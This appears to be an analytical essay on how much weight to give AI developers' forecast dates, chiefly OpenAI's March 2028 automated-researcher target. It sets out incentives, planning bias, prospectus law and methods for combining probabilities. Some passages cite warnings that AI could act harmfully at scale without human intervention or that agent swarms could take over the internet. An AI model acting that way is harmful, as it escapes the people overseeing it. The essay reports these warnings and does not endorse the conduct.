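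A forecast that AI will automate all office work depends mainly on what employers, customers and regulators do, and such forecasts have a poor record. An automated AI researcher would work inside the company that built it, where managers want to use it and nobody has to persuade a customer to switch. Altman's point about inertia is therefore a weaker objection to OpenAI's date of March 2028 than to forecasts about the whole economy. But good benchmark scores won't be enough to meet that date, because the system has to do a job, and the table's forecasts about jobs, from the radiologist to the mid-level engineer, did worse than its forecasts about tests.

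## Do developers know more than outsiders, or gain more from early dates?

Company leaders have a mixed record as forecasters, but some of their dates may rest on evidence that nobody else has seen. They also gain from naming early dates, whether or not the evidence supports them.

### What developers can see

A developer works with its models for months before the public gets them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In October 2026 it published hundreds of mathematical results from a model it had not released. If employees are typically three to seven months ahead of the public, and time horizons double every four months, their model can handle tasks 1.7 to 3.4 times as long as the best public model can.

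Early access to unreleased models helps developers a lot with a forecast for next summer, because next summer's public model may already be running inside the company, but it helps much less with a distant date. When Altman first named March 2028, it was 29 months away, and a seven-month lead covered about a quarter of that time. In December 2026, the same lead covers almost half of the remaining 15 months, so OpenAI's statements about March 2028 deserve more weight now than they did in 2025.

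Developers also have internal measurements, which they publish only in part. After METR's November report on Anthropic's faster progress, the AI Futures Project brought forward its forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher by at least a year. Its members study AI progress professionally, but they had missed something that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster progress in public, though, so part of the problem was that outsiders hadn't believed them.

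On 2 November Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its initial public offering that it might soon reach its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress caused by AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It based this forecast on internal measurements and on what it expected of its next models, and had so far found no existing model over the threshold. Outsiders could not have made that forecast because they had neither the measurements nor the models.

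In the same passage, however, Anthropic admitted that it had been slow to notice earlier increases in its speed of development and might miss the next one too. OpenAI's staff were also surprised by their own models. In November 2025 the company expected only very small discoveries in 2026, but six months later one of its models settled the unit distance conjecture.

Plans for computing power extend further into the future. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to have all the capacity promised in its agreements with Musk's company SpaceXAI by December 2026, and then to pay about $3.1 billion a month for it. But anyone can now read this in the prospectus, and the number of chips a company will have doesn't show which skills its models will gain.

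Developers can also help make their own forecasts come true. OpenAI decides how many people and chips to put into its automated researcher, and it can reassign both if the work falls behind. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or having AI build the next AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A developer has the most control over systems it builds for its own use, and much less over outcomes in biology or office work, where other people's decisions matter as much as its own.

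### What developers gain from early dates

Investors pay less for profits that arrive later. At a discount rate of 10–15% a year, delaying all of a company's profits by two years lowers its value by 17–24%. In November Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78, and the top of that range valued it at about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At that valuation, a two-year delay would remove $177–249 billion. A delay to powerful AI alone would lower the value by less, because much of it comes from products that Anthropic already sells, but even a tenth of that loss would be about $18–25 billion.

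Early dates also help developers with other audiences. Talented researchers may choose the company that seems closest to a historic result, and customers may sign contracts now for fear of falling behind. Governments act faster on a threat that seems near. Anthropic addressed its most definite forecast of powerful AI to the White House, and Hassabis has acknowledged choosing urgent language to get governments' attention.

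The people who work at these companies are also not a random sample of AI researchers. Suppose that 10% of AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2028, and that they are nine times as likely as the others to join a leading company. Half of the company's researchers will then hold that view before they have seen anything secret. If people who come to doubt it are more likely to leave, the share will rise even if nobody learns anything new. Hundreds of employees who agree on a date therefore don't amount to hundreds of independent opinions.

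The State of AI uses the same effect to defend the companies' sincerity. When Anthropic's head of alignment research spoke publicly about the danger of future systems shortly before the share sale, some people suspected a marketing plan. The site's simpler explanation is that a laboratory that recruits people who take the risk of extinction seriously will sometimes employ people who talk about it. That is a plausible answer to the charge of dishonesty, but sincere people can still be wrong about dates, especially if their employer selected them partly for their beliefs.

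### Why honest teams expect to finish early

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they have nothing to sell. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 university students finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55, about 1.6 times as long. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even their average estimate for the case where everything went as badly as it could, 49 days, was too short.

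In other experiments, people planned by imagining the steps ahead and paid little attention to how long similar jobs had taken them. The bias disappeared when the researchers had people connect their past experience to the new prediction. Observers, by contrast, overestimated how long someone else would take to finish. The record of AI forecasts looks much the same, with company leaders' forecasts mostly too early and outsiders' mostly too late.

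The planning fallacy applies directly to OpenAI's automated researcher, which is a project with a deadline. It applies less well to Clark's forecast, because he extrapolated public evidence about the whole field and was not estimating when his own team would finish a job. The error could be larger for an automated researcher than for a student's thesis, because a student knows what a finished thesis looks like, whereas nobody has built an automated researcher.

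Managers also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns from American finance chiefs over ten years. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the true return 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 36% of the time, and least often in periods of high uncertainty. Executives who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own companies. The study measures overly narrow ranges rather than optimism, but it is a good reason to widen a range as narrow as Hassabis's two to three years.

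Incentives can lead forecasters to add deliberate errors to their honest ones. Rogers and Stocken (2005), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, compared American managers' earnings forecasts with what their companies later earned. Managers were more willing to slant a forecast in the direction that suited them when investors would have had trouble detecting it. Companies report earnings every quarter, and auditors check the annual figures. AGI has no agreed definition, and a forecast of it may have no due date, so such a forecast is far easier to slant.

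### What it costs to be wrong

A forecast is better evidence if the forecaster has something to lose by being wrong. Someone who makes a forecast in an interview or an essay mostly risks their reputation. That risk seems to be small, since investors still valued Anthropic at about a trillion dollars after Amodei's missed forecast about code.

A system card is easier to contradict, because outside evaluators may test the same model. But the company chooses the measurements, and it has a reason to understate the results, since a dangerous capability may require it to add safeguards or delay a release. So when Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling its pace, its incentive was the opposite of the one behind most forecasts. Seven months later it told investors that it might soon cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Despite their different biases,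 the two documents together make it more likely that something changed at Anthropic during 2026.

Of these documents, the prospectus carries the most legal risk. Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company can usually defeat a private lawsuit over a forecast if it labelled the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings. This protection does not cover initial public offerings. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can also sue a company over a materially false or misleading registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

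This doesn't make every mistaken forecast in a prospectus illegal. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Courts can also dismiss a lawsuit when the company gave clear enough warnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission may ask a company to substantiate its claims before the sale, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains, but it doesn't vouch for the prospectus. Anthropic had to print on the cover that the Commission had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

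These rules discourage companies from exaggerating their promise or hiding dangers, but do little to stop them from exaggerating dangers. Shareholders can sue over a risk that Anthropic failed to mention, but have no reason to sue over one that never materialised. Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX's filing devoted 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News). Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such lists are commonly long (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

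When an AI company names rapid AI progress as a risk, investors may see it as a reason to buy as well as a warning. Anthropic's statement about its acceleration threshold appears among the risk factors, where the law does least to restrain exaggeration. IT之家 notes that sceptics will regard it as promotion for this reason. The statement is somewhat more credible because it refers to internal measurements. If no such measurements existed, Anthropic would have made a false statement of fact to investors, whatever its models did later. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the measurements exist, but much less confident about the timing implied by "soon".

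### Anthropic's prospectus beside Amodei's essays

Amodei is more specific about dates in his own essays than Anthropic is in the quoted parts of its prospectus. In September he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. In the prospectus, as quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic says AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but gives no timeframe.

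In the passages quoted in the press, Anthropic also makes bold claims about what powerful AI will do but is much less definite about when. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that Anthropic defines powerful AI for investors as AI that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and can run for weeks with little or no human help. This is close to Amodei's definition, but the article mentions none of his dates. Mint reports that Anthropic cites a research firm's estimate that AI will add $22.5 trillion to the world economy in total through 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low, without saying by how much.

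Anthropic was also vaguer than one of its founders had been earlier in the year. In May, Clark put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In June he and Marina Favaro wrote Anthropic's post on the subject, as Fortune (2026) reports. The post included a chart of how AI development had changed, which dated this stage "20XX?". Clark may not have changed his mind, since a company that publishes a date has to defend it to customers, regulators and its own staff, many of whom may disagree.

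These differences are evidence against the theory that companies name early dates mainly to attract investors, since the prospectus would be the obvious place for such dates. thezvi thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down the danger considerably. But a weaker version of the theory could still be true, because investors had already read Amodei's essays, so Anthropic could benefit from his dates without repeating them in a document for which it could be sued.

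The company also declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times for *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), citing the rules that restrict what a company may say during an offering. Its executives' silence that autumn is therefore not a sign that they had lost confidence in their dates.

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had all filed to do so by June, and that OpenAI's offering was now expected in 2027. In June, Altman and Pachocki softened OpenAI's March 2028 goal to having AI do a "significant fraction" of its research. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to prefer the weaker wording. But OpenAI had returned to the older goal by September, before its offering, so legal caution can't be the whole explanation.

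| Kind of statement | Example | Main cost of an error | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Altman's livestream, October 2025 | Reputation | Reporters drop the hedges |
| Essay | Amodei's warning, September 2026 | Reputation | The author wants to persuade |
| System card | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Outside evaluators may disagree | The company may understate risky abilities |
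| Prospectus | Anthropic, October and November 2026 | Lawsuits by shareholders | Too many risks and few dates |

### Does the spending match the dates?

A company that was certain of powerful AI within two years would buy as much computing power as it could. On his podcast in February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not doing so. Amodei said he was about 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within ten years, but closer to 50/50 on his hunch that it would take one to three years. A 50% chance within three years would put his median date in early 2029, two years after the earliest date in his January essay.

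He also explained that a company has to order computing power well before it needs it. If Anthropic bought enough for the revenue it would earn on the fastest path, and that revenue came even a year late, it could go bankrupt. Revenue could be late even if the technology arrived on time, because customers need time to adopt it. Amodei's caution about buying therefore doesn't prove that he privately doubts his dates. His caution fits the 50/50 odds he gave Patel, but is hard to reconcile with the certainty that headlines often attribute to him.

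By 10 November, Anthropic had committed itself to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer. Most of its big cloud contracts can't be cancelled, and it must pay several suppliers "regardless of actual usage", as the Wall Street Journal found in a draft that thezvi quotes. The National Law Review reports another $150–175 billion in possible payments under agreements without a fixed amount.

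To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs demand to last, but it doesn't need powerful AI to arrive in 2027. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest is spread through 2045. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so even without further growth its revenue would roughly match the first year's payments. It also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and expected $84.6 billion from selling shares. Together, the cash, investments and share sale would cover about three years of payments at the first year's rate, before wages and other costs.

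Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, whereas its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. A company would sign a short, expensive contract if it thought the next three years would be decisive, but also if it had too few chips for its present customers.

Even a pure bet on early AI reveals less about a company's confidence than its size suggests. Suppose that computing power costs $100 billion and earns $300 billion if a milestone arrives on time, but only $40 billion if it is late. The expected return exceeds the cost when

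p × 300 + (1 − p) × 40 > 100

where p is the probability that the milestone arrives on time. The purchase is worthwhile on average if p is above 23%. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $60 billion might refuse even at 80%. Large spending therefore rules out executives who privately think the whole story is nonsense, but it is compatible with almost any probability above that.

### Warnings, and whether they also sell

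A statement is more credible when it hurts the person who makes it. For example, Altman admitted in August 2026 that AI was changing the economy more slowly than he had expected, which gave customers and investors a reason to expect less. His admission is good evidence about jobs and sales, but not about what OpenAI's models can do.

The calls to slow down are harder to interpret, because a warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity also advertises the product. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus. Three days later it published the post on AI that builds itself, in which it asked the industry to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. A columnist in the Miami Herald observed that the company's safety message and its push for growth followed the same schedule.

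The State of AI replies that no bank selling shares in a company would want such headlines in the weeks before the sale. This argument is reasonable for warnings of extinction, which could bring regulation or frighten pension funds. It is weaker for the claim that AI will soon speed up its own development, because investors can like that claim and still worry about the danger.

The terms of Anthropic's proposal matter more than its timing. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. An industry-wide slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and it could protect a leading company from rivals who are catching up. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Chinese state media made a similar accusation, calling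 the warning "a response to Chinese competition".

People who dismiss the warnings have interests as well. The same article quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, calling the laboratories' fears a "distraction". Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. President Trump, who called the concerns "a hoax", had political reasons to keep the industry growing. It would be a mistake to discount Amodei's statements for self-interest and accept Huang's at face value.

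OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are stronger evidence than any call for a joint slowdown, because OpenAI itself gave something up. They are evidence that its staff took a danger seriously after an incident, but not that anyone at OpenAI can predict when an automated researcher will arrive.

### Which statements carry inside knowledge

The most useful test is whether a developer would have said the same thing without any special evidence. Musk could have made his claim about all digital work without inside knowledge, and an optimistic chief executive with an ordinary model might have given Hassabis's forecast of two to three years. Anthropic's statement that it may soon cross its acceleration threshold is different because the company cited a kind of evidence that only it has, was describing models close to completion, and made the statement where a false account of that evidence could lead to a lawsuit.

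How far ahead a forecast looks matters as much as how detailed it is. Inside knowledge is most useful for the next six months or so and becomes much less useful soon after. A developer who says what its next model will do is partly reporting what it already knows. Giving a date three years away requires extrapolating, usually, as Clark did, from trends that outsiders can also see.

A forecast is also more credible when its author offers to bet on it. When Marcus said there was not "a chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet its financial projections, thezvi replied that he would bet against anyone who offered odds reflecting that confidence. Companies rarely make such bets, but they could do something similar by giving an outside body a dated prediction of their next model's scores before training ends. OpenAI did nearly this for GPT-4's programming scores. No developer has done it for an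 automated coder or researcher, although the companies have the measurements to try.

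## How can a reader turn a developer's date into a probability?

Anyone planning around a developer's date needs a probability, and developers seldom give one. A reader can work one out by choosing a test, allowing for delay and adding an outside forecast. The example here is OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the calculation estimates the chance that the system will exist by the end of 2028. Counting from the start of December 2026, the end of March 2028 is 16 months away and the end of 2028 is 25 months away. Some of the inputs are made-up numbers that only show the method.

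### A test that an outsider could apply

OpenAI has described the automated researcher in several ways, so the reader has to pick one. Fortune describes a system that could set its own research questions. A system that only ran experiments that people had designed would be little more than the research intern that OpenAI says it has already built.

A test could, for example, use 20 finished but unpublished machine-learning papers. OpenAI's system would get the topic of each paper and as much compute as the researchers had used, but not their question or results. It would choose a question, run the experiments and write its own paper. People could watch and stop it for safety, but they couldn't suggest ideas or correct its mistakes. Referees would compare the two papers on each topic without knowing which came from the machine. The system would pass if they judged its paper at least as good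 on ten of the 20 topics. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents in a similar way, but used only two papers and supplied the research questions.

The reader also needs to decide beforehand how to count some awkward cases. In this example, OpenAI must have finished the system by 31 December 2028, but the test can take place up to six months later. The milestone counts as missed if OpenAI stops the project because it can't make the system safe, or if it claims success but refuses the test. A reader who cares only about what is technically possible would decide these cases differently and should expect a higher probability.

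### Allowing for delay

Todd found that what company leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months, so a reader can multiply the wait a developer predicts by one to three. For OpenAI's target, that gives a range from the end of March 2028 to the end of November 2030. As an illustration, a reader could assign an 80% chance to the system arriving in this range and a 20% chance to it arriving later or never.

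The reader also has to spread the 80% over the range. An even spread on a logarithmic scale treats equal percentage delays as equally likely, so a factor between 1 and 1.73 is as likely as one between 1.73 and 3. The probability that the system exists within t months, for t between 16 and 48, is then

probability = 0.8 × ln(t/16) ÷ ln 3

For the end of 2028, t is 25, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.446 ÷ 1.099 = 0.325, or about a third.

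| By the end of | Months from December 2026 | Delay factor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 16 | 1.00 | 0% |
| June 2028 | 19 | 1.19 | 13% |
| December 2028 | 25 | 1.56 | 32.5% |
| December 2029 | 37 | 2.31 | 61% |
| November 2030 | 48 | 3.00 | 80% |

The median date is late July 2029, 16 months after OpenAI's target.

The zero in the table's first row is plainly too low. OpenAI declared its research intern finished on time, and its models made significant discoveries in mathematics about two years earlier than it had forecast. If the reader moves an illustrative 10 points from the middle of the range to "on time or early", the probability for the end of 2028 rises from 32.5% to 38%. If she spreads the 80% evenly over months rather than percentage delays, it falls to 22.5%.

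The starting point matters about as much. Altman first gave the target date in October 2025, when it was 29 months away. If the factor applies to that wait, the end of 2028 is 1.31 times as far off as the target, and the probability is 20%. Counting from December 2026 is reasonable if OpenAI has kept the date because its work is on schedule, but October 2025 is the better starting point if it has kept the date out of habit.

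All these versions rely on the factor of one to three, which nobody has tested on promises of much more than a year. Sixteen months is not much longer, but an automated researcher is a new kind of system, and promises about shipping a known kind of product may be a poor guide to it. The students in Buehler, Griffin and Ross's study took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted to finish their theses. That is near the middle of the range, but writing a thesis is a different task from building an automated researcher.

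### Combining it with an outside forecast

Next, suppose a forecaster who doesn't work for a developer gives a 10% chance that the same milestone will be reached by the same date, judged by the same test. This number is also illustrative.

A common way to combine probabilities is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. If d is the developer's probability after the allowance for delay, o is the outsider's, and w is the weight on the developer, the combined probability P satisfies

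ln(P/(1 − P)) = w × ln(d/(1 − d)) + (1 − w) × ln(o/(1 − o))

The log-odds of 32.5% are −0.73 and those of 10% are −2.20. With equal weights the average is −1.46, or a probability of 19%. A weight of 25% on the developer gives 14%, and a weight of 75% gives 25%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) explains why log-odds are a natural unit. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, each new piece of evidence adds a certain amount to a person's log-odds. Averaging two people's log-odds therefore gives the view of someone whose evidence is of average strength. It also gives very low probabilities more weight than averaging the probabilities themselves would. In one of Neyman's examples, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each thinks the monster is about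 equally likely to be under either of the beds they haven't checked. Averaging their probabilities puts only 50% on the third bed, where the monster almost certainly is, while averaging their log-odds puts 95% on it.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. If two experts put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%, averaging log-odds gives 3.2% and averaging probabilities gives 5.5%. The 5.5% is exactly right if one expert has the correct model, the other has a wrong one, and the reader can't tell which. That could well describe OpenAI's target, since the company's internal evidence is either good or not. The choice has a small effect here. With equal weights, averaging probabilities gives 21% instead of 19%. If the outsider had said 1%, averaging probabilities would give 17% and averaging log-odds 6.5%, and the reader would have to decide which method's assumption was more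 realistic.

The reader's choice of outsider affects the result more than the choice of method. The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Raising the outsider's estimate from 10% to an illustrative 50% raises the combined probability from 19% to 41%, a larger change than choosing among the three weights produces. The developer's date, after the allowance for delay, would then bring the combined probability below the outsider's estimate.

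Researchers often make one more adjustment, called extremising, which pushes the combined forecast further from its starting point. Neyman illustrates why with a coin that may favour heads or tails to any degree. Two people who have each seen it land heads once should both give a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss. The combined forecast should also be two thirds if they saw the same toss, but three quarters if they saw different tosses, because they then have twice as much evidence. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, under its assumptions, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve a combined forecast than to harm it.

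For OpenAI's target, though, this adjustment could make the estimate much worse. Doubling the distance from 50%, measured in log-odds, would turn 19% into 5%. But 50% is only one possible starting point. If people who knew nothing about recent AI would have said 5%, another illustrative figure, doubling the distance from there would turn 19% into 50%. A plain average is safer, because nobody knows the right starting point, and insiders and outsiders base their forecasts on much of the same public evidence.

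### Counting a shared opinion once

The example so far includes one developer. Suppose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI made the same forecast as OpenAI. If the companies make the same mistakes, their forecasts would be weaker evidence than four independent ones and wouldn't justify four times the confidence.

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived a formula for N equally good experts whose log-odds have a correlation of ρ between each pair. Together they are worth

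N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. Four companies whose errors have an illustrative correlation of 0.8 are worth 4 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.2. Adding more companies barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion for numerical estimates and called such upper limits "remarkably low".

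| Correlation between companies | Four companies are worth | Any number of companies is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A reader can also apply Kahn's model to the running example, using the outsider's 10% as the starting point and the 50% weight as a discount for overconfidence. One company's forecast then raises the probability to 19%. Forecasts from four companies raise it to 21% if they have a correlation of 0.8, but to 68% if they are independent. A reader who mistakes correlated forecasts for independent ones can therefore end up with a probability more than three times too high.

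People are bad at making this correction by instinct. *Majority rules*, a review of experiments on how people use others' opinions, finds that participants "robustly fail" to allow for correlations between their sources. In one experiment, they failed even though researchers had told them that the forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8. In another, participants who read articles from several newspapers gave an opinion no more weight when the papers relied on different experts than when they all relied on the same one. Readers could easily make this mistake with news coverage of the March 2028 date, because most of the articles go back to one livestream.

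People did better when they knew a specific reason for the overlap, such as a common source, so it helps to list the reasons before choosing a correlation. Developers look at the same METR charts, hire from the same group of researchers and hear each other's forecasts. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that people's predictions become more correlated when they can see each other's, which can make the group less accurate. Outsiders' forecasts can overlap with developers' too, since many outsiders also extend METR's trend. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* recommends looking for independent sources, since highly correlated ones are unlikely to make a forecast more accurate. For an AI researcher, that might mean asking people who manage research projects rather than another person who follows benchmarks.

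### Three policies compared

Instead of using the combined forecast, a reader could take OpenAI's date at face value or ignore it. Taking it at face value might mean a 90% chance by the end of 2028, though this figure is illustrative because OpenAI has given no probability. A reader who ignores the date keeps the outsider's 10%.

| Policy | Probability by the end of 2028 | Brier score if the system arrives | Brier score if it doesn't |
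|---|---|---|---|
| Take the date at face value | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Stretch the date and combine it | 19% | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Ignore the date | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The best reason to take OpenAI's date at face value is that OpenAI can see models that nobody else has and can move people and chips to the project if it falls behind. This approach also suits someone who has to be ready for the earliest realistic date, such as a regulator who will need two years to pass a rule. It fails when a reader treats a target as a promise, or when OpenAI meets the date only by making the goal easier. The reader can also end up spending a lot of money on preparations that may be years early.

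Ignoring a developer's date can be sensible for a reader who already uses a good outside forecast. The forecaster has read what OpenAI says and discounted it, so a reader who adds OpenAI's date to the forecast counts it twice. Ignoring the date is a mistake when developers have seen something that outsiders have missed or haven't believed, as happened with Anthropic's faster progress in 2026.

Stretching and combining works best when the two sides err in opposite directions. Company leaders have mostly been too early so far and outsiders too late, so an average cancels part of both errors. Averaging doesn't help when both sides overlook the same thing, such as a long, coordinated slowdown that could make every forecast too early, or a faster way of training models that could make them all too late. The calculation can also make guesses look precise, and a reader who forgets where the 10%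 came from may take the 19% too seriously.

A reader can choose between the policies using the Brier score, since over many similar forecasts the policy whose probability is closest to the true frequency gets the best average score. Combining the date does better than ignoring it if such targets succeed, within the same margin of delay, more than about 14% of the time. Taking the date at face value does best only if they succeed more than about 54% of the time. The developers' record on jobs makes 54% look too high for a milestone this demanding. The evidence against 14% is much weaker, so the serious choice is between combining the date and ignoring it.

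### When the weight changes a decision

Often the reader doesn't need to know the right weight. Suppose a research institute could write rules now for projects run by AI systems, at a cost of 1 unit. If an automated researcher arrives by the end of 2028 and the institute has no rules, it loses 20 units. The rules prevent that loss, so they are worth writing if 20 × P is greater than 1, which means a probability above 5%. In general,

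threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it prevents

These costs are illustrative. All three weights on the developer's forecast give a probability above 5%, and so does the outsider's forecast alone, so the institute should write the rules without spending time arguing about how far to trust OpenAI.

Now suppose the institute is considering a precaution that costs 4 units, such as redesigning its training programme for young researchers, and that this too would prevent a loss of 20 units. The precaution is worth taking only if the probability of that loss without it is above 20%.

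| Weight on the developer | Probability | Precaution that costs 1 | Precaution that costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 50% | 19% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 75% | 25% | Worth it | Worth it |

The redesign is now worth it only if the weight on the developer is above about 55%. More generally, the choice among the three weights changes the decision only when the threshold is between 14% and 25%. The precaution is worth taking at all three weights below that range and at none above it.

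A wrong choice also does the least harm when the decision is close. At 19%, the redesign would save 3.8 units on average and cost 4, so choosing it would lose the institute an average of 0.2 units. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds would give 21% and reverse the decision, again with little gained or lost. The institute could reasonably wait a few months for better evidence if waiting doesn't make the redesign harder.

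A precaution that works only partly needs a higher probability to justify it. If the rules had a one-in-two chance of preventing the loss, they would be worth writing only if the probability were above 10%. A reader who ignored OpenAI's date would then be undecided, while a reader who gave it any of the three weights would still favour writing the rules.

### Signs that should change the weight

A reader should give OpenAI's forecast more weight if the company publishes a test for its automated researcher well before March 2028 and lets outsiders run it, and less if the company makes the goal easier or repeats the date mainly in material meant to attract investors. A long pause in its research would lower the probability that OpenAI meets the date, even if the company had been honest and well informed.

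OpenAI publishes progress figures that readers can check. In a November update, it reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If the log-odds of success keep rising at the same pace, the rates should reach about 64% and 57% by March 2027.

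A reader can decide now what those results would mean. Suppose, for illustration, that the longer tasks have an 80% chance of reaching 57% on schedule if the automated researcher will arrive by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance if it won't. Reaching 57% on schedule would then double the odds of arrival by that date, raising the probability from 19% to 32%. Falling short would cut the odds by two-thirds, lowering the probability to 7%. The evidence won't be perfectly clear, because researchers may give better agents harder tasks.

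The weakest skills matter more than the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those for launching one and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, the agents would complete all three about 7% of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A large rise in the lowest success rates would be a much better reason to trust the 2028 date than another rise in the highest.

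Rising use of agents is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that agents can replace researchers. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September.

Researchers' answers about what they would give up to keep the agents are more revealing. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The compute answer implies a factor of only about 1.3 under Greenblatt's formula for research pace. Both are well below the fourfold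 gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March. People may be reluctant to lose colleagues even hypothetically, so the true factor could be higher. If respondents in a later survey would give up 75% of their colleagues, that would imply a fourfold gain and justify giving OpenAI's date more weight.

Who comes up with new ideas may be the best sign, since an automated researcher has to produce them. The same article reports that OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some pre-training specialists said they had developed certain solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. One of these specialists thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but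 wasn't at all sure this would last. If most teams start crediting agents with their main ideas during 2027, a weight of 25% will be too low.

If the date passes without an automated researcher, one may still arrive later. By the delay calculation alone, a system that hasn't arrived by the end of 2028 has a 42% chance of arriving during 2029. If OpenAI then announces a new date, the reader should keep measuring the delay from the old one. Otherwise, each new forecast would look as good as the first, even if the company had missed every earlier date.
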